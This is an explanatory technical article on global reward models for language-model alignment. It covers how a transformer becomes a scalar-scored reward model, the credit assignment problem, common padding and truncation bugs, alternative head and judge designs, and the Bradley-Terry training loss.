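# Global reward models for language model alignment: building them from transformers and assigning credit from a single score

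## Reward models that score a whole completion

A global reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single score for the pair. Developers use these scores to train language models toward answers that people prefer, and to choose among several answers a model has written. They usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a trained language model with a small layer that outputs a single number.

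The reward model gives one score to the whole answer. The language model chooses the answer's words one after another, sometimes hundreds of them, and the score doesn't show which choices made the answer good or bad. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a system learns from rewards for its actions, call this the credit assignment problem.

### How a language model writes

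A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw turns up a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The text that the user supplies is the prompt, $x$, and the text that the model adds is the completion, $y$. Each draw depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole completion is a product with one factor per token:

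$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the completion's earlier tokens.

Most current language models are transformers, which can be divided into a backbone and an output head. The backbone turns the token sequence into one vector per position, called the hidden state. In a model that writes from left to right, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the last one can carry information about the entire text. The output head multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to get one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A reward model keeps the backbone but replaces the output head with a scalar head, which returns a single number. *Reward Modeling*, which Lambert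 wrote for a textbook on the subject, describes the common version, in which the scalar head computes the score from the last token's hidden state.

### From human comparisons to a reward

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used such choices to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Hired labelers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The team then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices, assuming that people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring summary when the gap between the two scores is larger. Finally, the language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal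 policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model to make high-scoring summaries more probable. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' own authors in 61% of comparisons. For a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the rate was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of the gain, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

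*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine completions per prompt. Labelers preferred the completions of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In both projects, people compared entire texts without marking which sentence decided their choice, so the comparisons do not record which tokens mattered. A reward model trained on them lacks this information too. Stiennon and colleagues note that theirs gives a reward for an entire summary and none at the steps in between.

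### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a decision process. At each step the system is in a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns numbers to what happens. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation in these terms, much as other researchers do. The state $s_h$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the completion so far. The action $a_h$ is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, so $s_{h+1}=s_h\circ a_h$, where $\circ$ means joining two pieces of text.

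The language model being trained is the policy, $\pi$, which maps each prefix to a probability for each possible next token. A trajectory, $\xi$, is a prompt with its entire completion, treated as a sequence of decisions. The horizon, $H$, is the number of decisions in that sequence. It was below 48 for the Reddit summaries but can reach many thousands for a long chain of reasoning.

This process differs from a robot's or a chess player's in two ways. Appending a token always has the same result, so the only randomness comes from the policy. Tokens are also only ever added, so exactly one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, whereas many sequences of moves can lead to the same chess position. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a branch for every possible next token.

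### Global and local reward models

Swamy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward model by the form of the score. Write $\Xi$ for the set of all trajectories. A global reward model is a function

$$r:\Xi\to\mathbb{R}$$

that takes in a whole trajectory and puts out one real number. The definition places no condition on how the number comes about. A transformer with a scalar head is the standard case: the prompt and the full completion go in, and the score comes out.

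A local reward model gets its score by adding up a policy's log-probabilities over the tokens of the completion:

$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

If a policy gives the three tokens of a completion the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and the completion's score is the sum, −2.41. This is also the logarithm of the probability of the whole completion. Every policy defines a local reward model in this way and can be recovered from it, so training one amounts to training the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on human comparisons, uses this equivalence. In DPO, each token contributes the scaled difference between its log probabilities under the policy and under a fixed reference model, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}$, where $\beta$ is the scaling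 constant. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works out what these terms mean token by token.

Local and global reward models both assign a single score to each trajectory. A local model gets that score by adding up per-token rewards, each of which depends on one token and the prefix before it, while a global model gives only the total.

### What "non-Markovian" means for text

Swamy and colleagues describe global reward models as "trajectory-level (i.e. non-Markovian)". A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the state contains, which was understood long before language models.

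*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studies rewards that depend on history. One of its examples is a reward for delivering coffee, given only if somebody asked for coffee beforehand. If the state records only the present situation, the same delivery is rewarded on one occasion and not on another, and the standard planning algorithms, which assume Markovian rewards, do not apply. The paper solves this by adding the relevant history to the state. Once the state includes whether a request is outstanding, the reward is Markovian again. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) formally defines a decision process with non-Markovian rewards as an ordinary one except that its reward function takes the sequence of states so far as input. An optimal policy for the process with the enlarged state translates back into an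 optimal policy for the original. Rewarding a robot only the first time it reaches a goal requires just one extra bit of state.

Human judgments are a natural source of rewards that depend on history. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out that when people watch a clip of a simulated robot, earlier events affect how they judge later ones, and a few striking moments weigh heavily. They trained a reward model in which each step's reward could depend on earlier steps and had its own weight. On a set of maze tasks, robots trained with this model scored 49 on average, against 20 with a Markovian reward learned from the same human comparisons. On robot-arm tasks, the scores were much closer, at 75 and 73. An older history-dependent design did worse than the Markovian reward on the arm tasks, so access to history does not explain the whole improvement.

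Unlike the state in those robot examples, a text prefix already contains the complete history, because it includes every token written so far. The state needs no added record of earlier events. When the end token arrives, any score that depends on the whole trajectory is therefore a function of the current state and the current action. So even a global score is Markovian, in the strict sense of the older literature, when the state is the prefix. Swamy and colleagues' label means only that the score is a function of the whole trajectory and is not given as a sum of rewards for individual tokens.

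Treating prefixes as states is convenient, but it makes the states about as numerous as they can be, whereas the planning researchers worked hard to keep their enlarged states few. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{225}$ possible texts of 48 tokens. A learner in a maze passes through the same junction repeatedly and can compare what happened after each turn, but a language model that writes freely will rarely produce the same long prefix twice.

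### Paying the score at the last token

The conversion of a global score into a Markovian reward takes one line. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it as a reward for tokens that is zero everywhere except at the end:

$$r_{\text{token}}(s_h,a_h)=\begin{cases}r(\xi) & \text{if } a_h \text{ is the end-of-sequence token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

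The sum of these rewards over a trajectory is $r(\xi)$, because all the other terms are zero. A policy that maximizes the expected sum therefore maximizes the expected score, and algorithms that require a Markovian reward can use these rewards without modification. The same construction works when the score comes from an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on models that abandon unpromising lines of reasoning, uses it this way.

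Real training runs differ from the formula in one detail. The penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point usually applies at each token, so the earlier tokens also receive nonzero amounts, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. Those amounts reflect how probable a token was under the original model, not what the labelers liked.

We can also treat the full completion, rather than each token, as one action. The task is then a contextual bandit, in which the system sees a context, acts once and receives a reward, and the episode ends. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable training methods, presents both the per-token and the full-completion descriptions. Ouyang and colleagues call their training environment a bandit, although the algorithm they ran on it updates token probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in this practice of learning the reward for whole completions and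 then optimizing per token.

*RL in Name Only (2025)* goes further and argues that the token-level process, in which states are prefixes and the reward comes only at the end, reduces to a bandit problem. This is correct about what the reward contains, since assigning the score to the last token adds no information to it. The token-level description is still useful because it lets a researcher ask what score to expect from a half-written completion, a question that makes no sense if the completion is one indivisible action.

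### A summary that contradicts itself

Suppose that a prompt contains twenty reviews of a kettle, evenly divided, and asks for a short summary with a verdict. One completion opens with "Reviewers recommend this kettle", lists some features, and closes with "Reviewers advise against buying it". With reviews so mixed, a reader could accept either verdict. The two together make the summary useless. Let the reward model give 1 to a consistent summary and 0 to a contradictory one:

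| | Last sentence recommends | Last sentence advises against |
|---|---|---|
| **First sentence recommends** | 1 | 0 |
| **First sentence advises against** | 0 | 1 |

Giving each sentence a fixed score and adding the scores cannot reproduce this table. Let the two possible first sentences have scores $a$ and $a'$, and the two possible last sentences $b$ and $b'$. The consistent summaries require $a+b=1$ and $a'+b'=1$, so $a+a'+b+b'$ must equal 2. The contradictory ones require $a+b'=0$ and $a'+b=0$, so the same sum must equal 0. Both cannot hold, so the value of each sentence depends on the other sentence in the summary.

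A reward that depends on the prefix avoids this problem. It can be 0 for the first sentence, then 1 for the last if the last sentence agrees with what came before and 0 if it doesn't. But this puts all the blame for an inconsistency on the last sentence just because it came last, and many other ways of dividing the score add up to the same total.

Under the end-of-sequence rule, every token in the contradictory summary gets a reward of 0. The consistent summary also gets zeros, except for a 1 on the end-of-sequence token, which both summaries share and which had no part in the contradiction. The harmless list of features in the middle gets the same zeros as the two verdicts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* notes that when a long completion gets one final reward, it remains hard to know which tokens were responsible. Even an experiment on the kettle summary wouldn't identify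 one verdict as responsible, because reversing either one alone raises the score from 0 to 1.

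## Turning a language model into a reward model

Replacing a language model's output head with a scalar head takes a few lines of code. According to Lambert, most of the work is in preparing the data correctly and running the training across many machines.

### Swapping the head

A developer starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model's weights, usually one that has already learned the task from examples. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization project with public models. They built their reward model from the model that had learned to imitate human summaries. Swamy and colleagues also started from this kind of checkpoint.

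The choice of checkpoint can matter more than any change to the head. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge answers to questions about images and videos. With the standard design and the same training data, a model built on Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 63.0% accuracy over six benchmarks, while one built on Molmo2-4B, which is about the same size, averaged 54.0%.

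The checkpoint's output head multiplies the last hidden state, $h_T$, by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Take a model of width 4,096, meaning that each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. The matrix then holds

$$128{,}256\times 4{,}096=525{,}336{,}576$$

weights. The developer deletes $U$ together with the softmax and puts in a single vector $u$ of 4,096 weights. The score is the inner product of $u$ with the hidden state, often with a constant $b$ added:

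$$r(x,y)=u^\top h_T+b$$

If the width were three, with $h_T=(0.5,\,-1,\,2)$ and $u=(0.4,\,0.1,\,0.3)$, the score without the constant would be $0.2-0.1+0.6=0.7$.

So the swap removes about 525 million weights and adds 4,096, making the model roughly a fifteenth smaller. Some smaller models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to compute output probabilities. They still need the matrix for the lookup, so the swap does not make them smaller.

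The score has no upper or lower limit and no natural zero. If two completions of the same prompt end in hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$, their scores differ by $u^\top(h_A-h_B)$, because the constant term cancels. Before training, $u$ is random, so the ranking is too. Training on human comparisons adjusts $u$, and usually the backbone too, until preferred completions tend to score higher.

### What goes in

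The reward model needs the prompt as well as the completion, because "Reviewers recommend this kettle" can be a good summary of one set of reviews and a false summary of another. The program joins the two texts in the layout the checkpoint was trained on. For a chat model, this is the chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The completion goes in as the assistant's turn. Huang and colleagues, who worked with an older kind of model, used a plain layout of the forum's name, the post's title, the post, the label "TL;DR:" and the summary.

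The end-of-text token, or the chat template's end-of-turn token, follows the completion. It distinguishes a complete answer from one that stops halfway, and it gives the reward model a fixed position at which to output its score.

### Why the score comes from the last token

A hidden state contains no information about later tokens, so the state after "Reviewers recommend this kettle" is the same whether the summary goes on to recommend the kettle or warn against it. A score computed from that state would therefore be the same for the consistent summary and the contradictory one. Only the state at the last token can reflect the whole summary, including whether it contradicts itself.

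A program can apply $u$ at an earlier position without raising an error, and the result looks like an ordinary score. For a summary that ends "leave me alone?", Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 at the question mark, −1.83 at "alone" and −3.93 at "me". Reading the score one token early makes it too low by 0.41, and two tokens early by 2.48. For all the models they used, the values before the end token were almost all negative.

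Some developers add a token just for reading out the score. *ToolComp* (2025), which trained reward models for language models that use software tools, placed a reward token after the completion, followed by an end token. The score comes from the reward token, which attends to the full answer.

### Four ways to corrupt the score

**Padding on the wrong side.** A program processes a batch of texts as rows of a table and fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. A mask holds 1 for each real token and 0 for each padding token. Lambert's example code finds the last real token by summing the mask and subtracting one, which is correct when the padding is on the right. With padding on the left, a seven-token text in a row of ten occupies positions 3 to 9, counting from zero, but the code picks position 6, the text's fourth token. This mistake is easy to make because programs that generate text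 from a batch of prompts pad on the left. Picking the highest position where the mask is 1 works in both cases. A test for the error is to compare a completion's score when processed alone with its scores in a batch beside a much longer completion, padded first on one side and then on the other. The scores should agree apart from rounding.

**Padding with the end token.** Huang and colleagues locate the first padding token and step back by one. This works because their padding token has no other use. Many developers use the end token for padding too, which Huang and colleagues advise against because a language model trained that way may never learn to stop. It also makes the reward readout one token too early, because the search stops at the real end token and then steps back. In the example above, this returns 0.24 instead of 0.65. The error is worse if a chat template's end-of-turn token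 is also used for padding. The search can then stop at the end of the user's turn, before the completion begins, and every answer to that prompt gets the same score. Scoring a good answer and a page of nonsense for the same prompt reveals this problem. Printing the token at the readout position in every row, and checking that it is the end token, detects the milder error of reading one token too early.

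Every training run sets a maximum input length, and longer inputs are truncated. Cutting the end of an input removes the conclusion and the end token, while cutting the start removes the instructions. If two completions differ only after the cut, they become the same input and receive exactly the same score, even if one later contradicts itself. Huang and colleagues shortened the post and left the summary whole. When the formatted post exceeded 512 tokens, they dropped its last paragraph, which in one case reduced it from 519 tokens to 449. One can test for truncation by reversing the meaning of the last sentence in a long completion and scoring it again, then doing the same with the first instruction in the prompt. If the score does not change at all, the model never received the changed words.

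**A missing end token.** A language model that reaches its length limit stops mid-sentence, so the last real token is an ordinary word. A head trained only on end tokens hasn't learned what to output there. Huang and colleagues discard such scores during reinforcement learning. Adding an end token gives the reward model a familiar input, but it also makes the unfinished text look finished. A developer can measure how much a missing end token changes the score by scoring a few hundred finished completions with and without their end tokens, and can then make the program reject any row that lacks one.

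### A linear layer or a small network

The head need not be a single vector. A small neural network can first mix the 4,096 numbers into a new list, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and only then reduce the list to one score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared such heads on a seven-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, trained on about 200,000 comparisons. They recommend two layers with the SiLU function, which multiplies each number by its own sigmoid. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Molmo2-4B. Both teams tested on VL-RewardBench, a set of paired answers to questions about images, and both report accuracy averaged over its categories:

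| Head | Zhang and colleagues, VL-RewardBench | Yang and colleagues, VL-RewardBench | Yang and colleagues, average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70.3 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Two layers, Tanh | 73.7 | 69.1 | 60.5 |
| Two layers, SiLU | 75.6 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

Yang and colleagues write that the two teams reached the same finding. Both teams did prefer the same head, but the gain on the shared benchmark was 5.3 points in one study and 0.1 in the other. In the second study, the Tanh head did best on that benchmark but had the worst average.

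Other results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that much of their gain is noise. As they added layers to the SiLU head, its accuracy went from 75.6 to 70.8, then 68.6, then 72.7. They also tried two layers with no nonlinear function between them. Two linear maps in a row make another linear map, so this head can't compute anything the single layer can't, yet it scored 2.9 points higher than the single layer on a second benchmark. Their comparison with other kinds of reward model includes one that they describe as having a linear head, and it scores 75.6 on VL-RewardBench, the same as the two-layer head in the table. Either that description is wrong, or two linear heads can differ by as much as the supposed improvement.

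Both studies tested these heads only on questions about images and video. The head works the same way in a text model, so the two-layer version is worth trying there. It is also small, with about 2.6 million weights in Yang and colleagues' model, compared with four billion in the rest of the model. But its gain nearly vanished from one image model to another, so we can't predict how large it would be on text, and a linear layer remains a reasonable default.

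The starting values of $u$ have received less attention. Huang and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width (about 0.016 at width 4,096). If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, the first scores also spread over a range of about 1, however wide the model is. If $u$ started at zero, every completion would get the same score, and the first training step could change only the head, because the gradient reaching the backbone is multiplied by $u$. Yang and colleagues also use small random weights, but they do not test this choice in their ablations.

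### One hidden state or many, frozen or trained

The head can also take the average of all the completion's hidden states instead of only the last one. Yang and colleagues found almost no difference, with 64.8% for the last token and 64.6% for the average. Combining the first and last states did slightly worse, at 62.7% to 63.4%. The last token and the average probably scored about the same because the backbone was also being trained, so it could learn to put the relevant information in whichever hidden states the head used.

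Pooling helped more in a text-only project. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts had labeled 572 question-paper pairs for whether the question takes effort to answer, whether it cites evidence, and whether it refers to the paper's actual content. With a small transformer as the head, pooling the last 50 hidden states raised accuracy from 69% to 72%, while pooling 128 gave 71%. A simpler network as the head reached only 65% to 67% with the same 50 states.

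Those first figures come from training only the head while keeping the backbone's weights frozen. Training the backbone too raised the best result from 72% to 73%. With 572 labeled pairs and three labels each, one percentage point is at most 17 labels, so the two results are practically the same. Freezing the backbone is appealing at this scale because the head trained in under half an hour on a single graphics processor.

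A linear head on a frozen backbone may not do as well. It has 4,096 adjustable numbers and can only pick up qualities that the language model already represents along a single direction. Sharma and colleagues gave their frozen model a far larger head, which predicts yes-or-no labels instead of ranking completions. Developers of ordinary preference models usually let the backbone change. Yang and colleagues do so through LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices added to them.

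### Where the design came from and who uses it

The method for turning a language model into a reward model has hardly changed since 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) put a randomly initialized linear layer on top of GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with a model already trained to summarize. Ouyang and colleagues describe the step as removing the "unembedding" layer (the output matrix) and training the model to output a scalar.

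*CRISP* (September 2026), a paper on judging cultural appropriateness, adds a randomly initialized linear head to each of two Qwen3 models, reads the last non-padding token, and trains all the weights on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) teaches the same construction with library code that gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a single output. Standard software supports this design directly, which probably helps keep it common.

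These sources are research papers and textbooks, and the companies that build the strongest models rarely describe their reward models in this much detail. The developers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 were already using different designs. ByteDance's Seed 1.5-VL and Kuaishou's Keye-VL used reward models that generate written verdicts, while Xiaomi's MiMo-VL used two reward models, one for text-only questions and one for questions with images. As of late 2026, the scalar head is well documented in open research, but how much the leading companies rely on it is unknown.

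### Judges that keep the softmax

The main alternative leaves the language model intact and prompts it to judge the completion. The prompt contains the question, the completion and an instruction such as "Is this answer correct?", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. Lambert calls models of this kind generative reward models. The score is still global because it applies to the whole completion.

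The two designs are closer than they look. Let $U_{\text{Yes}}$ and $U_{\text{No}}$ be the rows of the output matrix for the two answers. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the total cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}=(U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}})^\top h_T$$

This is a linear scalar head with $u=U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$. The judge gets this vector from ordinary language training, whereas a reward model starts with a random one, so the judge can give usable scores before it is trained on any human comparisons. It can also still generate text, which lets it reason about the answer before giving a verdict, but the final score then depends on which reasoning the model sampled.

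Some judges read two answers and name the better one. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on the same data. Averaged over two image benchmarks, their scalar model scored 70.0% and a judge that outputs only "1" or "2" scored 71.2%. The same kind of judge without any training scored 58.7%. R1-Reward, a judge that reasons at length and was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 76.8%. The scalar model beat R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench, 75.6% to 71.4%. R1-Reward's overall lead came from the other benchmark, where it scored 79.6% on coding against the scalar model's 49.3%, and 99.6% on safety and bias against 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more training data on coding and safety would close the gap, but they did not test this in the comparison.

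They also tried a hybrid that writes a critique and then scores it with a scalar head. It averaged 60.4%, which they attribute to the quality of its critiques.

On a narrow task, a reward model trained on a small amount of expert data can outperform a judge with broad general ability. In Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-5 prompted without examples agreed with the experts on 53% of the labels, while the trained reward model agreed with them on 72%. The judges in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures understate how well a current model could do as a judge.

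The scalar head has a clearer advantage in computation. It processes each completion once and generates no text. A judge that compares answers two at a time needs six comparisons to rank four candidates, and it may generate a page of reasoning for each comparison. Reinforcement learning requires scores for very many completions, so Zhang and colleagues chose the scalar design despite R1-Reward's higher average.

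### Very long inputs

A completion can now be the entire record of an agent's work, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, the errors it met and the changes it made. The reward model still computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the record, but in practice the length limit becomes the main problem. A record of 30,000 tokens is about fifteen times as long as *CRISP*'s limit and exceeds even the 24,576 tokens that Yang and colleagues allow. Truncation could remove the step that ruined the task, and a single hidden state of a few thousand numbers has to summarize everything that remains.

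*SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, makes the judgment more explicit. Its scorer reads the finished record and rates it from 0 to 1 on each criterion in a rubric written for the task. The total is a weighted sum of these ratings:

$$s(\xi)=\sum_k w_k\,q_k(\xi)$$

Here $q_k$ is the rating on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A failed repair that came closer to the faulty code can score higher than another failed repair, a difference that a simple test of the final program would not show. The paper calls its scorer a process reward model because it judges how the agent worked, but the scorer gives one score per trajectory, so it is global in Swamy and colleagues' sense. Each criterion applies to the entire trajectory, so the sum does not divide the score among the steps.

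*SeekJudge* (2026) scores agents that operate a computer through its screen. It combines a score for the whole record with the average of the scores for each step. Adding the step scores instead would have rewarded an agent for taking more steps. The step term has a weight of 2, the only value the project tried.

When several candidates share a long prompt, much of the computation goes to processing that prompt again for each one. Yang and colleagues instead put all the candidates in a single sequence after the prompt and compute a score at the last token of each. With four answers to a question about a video, this made scoring up to 3.9 times as fast. Average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 64.8% on Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% on Qwen3-VL-4B, where separate scoring was still slightly better at comparing pairs.

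In the joint design, each answer's hidden state can draw on the answers before it, so its score depends on which answers those are and on their order. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to discourage a preference for particular positions. Strictly speaking, the joint model does not meet the definition of a global reward model, because the score it gives an answer is not a function of that trajectory alone.

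### What a linear head lets an analyst trace

A single vector $u$ makes one kind of analysis simple. Inside a transformer, each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, and the final hidden state comes from that total. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses this to split a reward model's score into one term for the input token's initial vector and one for every part of every layer:

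$$r=u^\top h_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell}\left(u^\top a_\ell+u^\top m_\ell\right)+b$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ at the last token. A model with 32 layers yields 65 terms plus the constant. The equation omits a rescaling of the total just before the head. This rescaling depends on all the terms together, so the split is exact only if the scaling factor is held fixed.

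Nadaf applied the method to two public reward models, using about 695 pairs of completions for each. In Skywork-Reward, which has an ordinary scalar head, the score gap between the better and worse completion reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. The last feed-forward sublayer was among the ten largest terms for nearly every pair. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores, the gap formed earlier and less regularly.

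The size of a part's term in the sum was a poor guide to how much the score depends on that part. Nadaf took the output of one part at a time from the worse completion, inserted it into the computation for the better one, and measured how far the score moved. For a pair that tested helpfulness, the largest terms in Skywork-Reward's sum came from the last three feed-forward parts, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but replacing outputs in the first two layers moved the score most, by up to 30.31. An early part contributes little to the sum directly, but every later layer builds on its output. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between a part's term and its measured effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Three pairs per model are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they are enough to show that reading the terms can't replace measuring the effects.

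The same vector can be compared with directions in the hidden state that represent concepts. In Skywork-Reward, Nadaf found that the directions for confidence and hedging both point partly the same way as $u$, with cosines of 0.261 and 0.245. We would not expect a model that rewards confidence to reward hedging too, so the two directions probably share something more general than the concepts they are named after.

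All of these terms are measured at the final token, where attention has already combined information from the whole text. For the contradictory kettle summary, the split could show how much each layer lowered the score, but not how much of the drop came from the opening verdict and how much from the closing one.

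## Training the score on human comparisons and checking it

A new scalar head produces random scores, and there are no correct scores to train it on because the labelers only chose between completions. The standard loss for reward models turns those choices into a training signal. It comes directly from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From choices to a loss

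The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$. The chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so an item with twice its rival's strength wins two times out of three. A reward model's scores can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p=e^{r}$. Let $r_c$ be the score of the completion that the labeler chose, $y_c$, and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, $y_r$. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{r_c}$ gives

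$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}=\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss. We look for the weights $\theta$ under which the labelers' actual choices are as probable as possible. If the $n$ comparisons are independent, the probability of all of them is a product of $n$ such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimize:

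$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_c^{(i)}-r_r^{(i)}\big)$$

The logarithm makes the loss penalize confident mistakes heavily. If a model's probability for one of the labelers' choices falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss for that comparison rises by 2.3, even though the average probability across all comparisons hardly changes.

Swamy and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. With a linear head, $r_c-r_r=u^\top(h_c-h_r)$, so the features are the differences between the two last hidden states and the weights are the entries of $u$. Unlike in ordinary logistic regression, the features change during training because the backbone is trained too.

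### One comparison worked through

Suppose that the chosen completion scores 1.3 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.9, and $\sigma(0.9)=0.711$, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 71.1%. The loss is $-\log 0.711=0.341$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_c-\nabla_\theta r_r\big)$$

The first factor, here $1-0.711=0.289$, scales this pair's update to the model's parameters. The second gives the update's direction, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. If the labeler had picked the other completion, the loss would have been 1.241 and the first factor 0.711. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 3, the first factor is only 0.047. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

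The labeler's choice determines only which completion's score the update raises and which it lowers. Each choice therefore provides at most one bit of information, whether the completions are 40 tokens long or 40,000. The reward model has to learn what distinguishes good completions from bad ones from many such choices.

### Scores from different prompts

Add any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the completion. It disappears from every comparison:

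$$\big(r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the score of every completion of prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine $c(x)$. Raw scores therefore only rank completions of the same prompt. A poem that scores 2.0 and a proof that scores 0.5 may be equally good answers to their prompts, or the proof may be better. A developer who keeps every completion above a fixed score, or averages scores over a mixed set of prompts, relies on offsets that training left arbitrary.

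Some developers set the score's zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a variance of one. These adjustments keep reinforcement learning from starting with a large arbitrary offset, but a single constant for the whole dataset can't remove differences between prompts.

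Centering scores within each prompt removes differences in average score between prompts. The developer samples several completions of one prompt and subtracts their average score from each. If three completions of one prompt score 5.1, 4.8 and 4.5, and three completions of another score −1.0, −1.3 and −1.6, both sets become 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Also dividing by the standard deviation puts the prompts on a common scale, but it magnifies noise where the scores were nearly equal. After centering, three poor answers can have the same scores as three excellent ones.

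Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) proposed setting the offset $c(x)$ during training by adding a small multiple of $(r_c+r_r)^2$ to the loss. This pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. But this choice of offset is only a convention, so the scores still don't measure quality across prompts.

### A complete training run

Swamy and colleagues trained on the Reddit summarization data with Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, on 117,000 summaries to imitate. They then swapped in a linear head and trained all the weights on 92,900 comparisons. (The original paper counts 64,832; the split that they used is larger.) Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give a more recent recipe for a general-purpose reward model:

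| Setting | Swamy and colleagues | Wang, Donoway and Murfet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pythia, after imitation training | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
| Comparisons | 92,900 summary pairs | 74,508 pairs from Skywork's public mix |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
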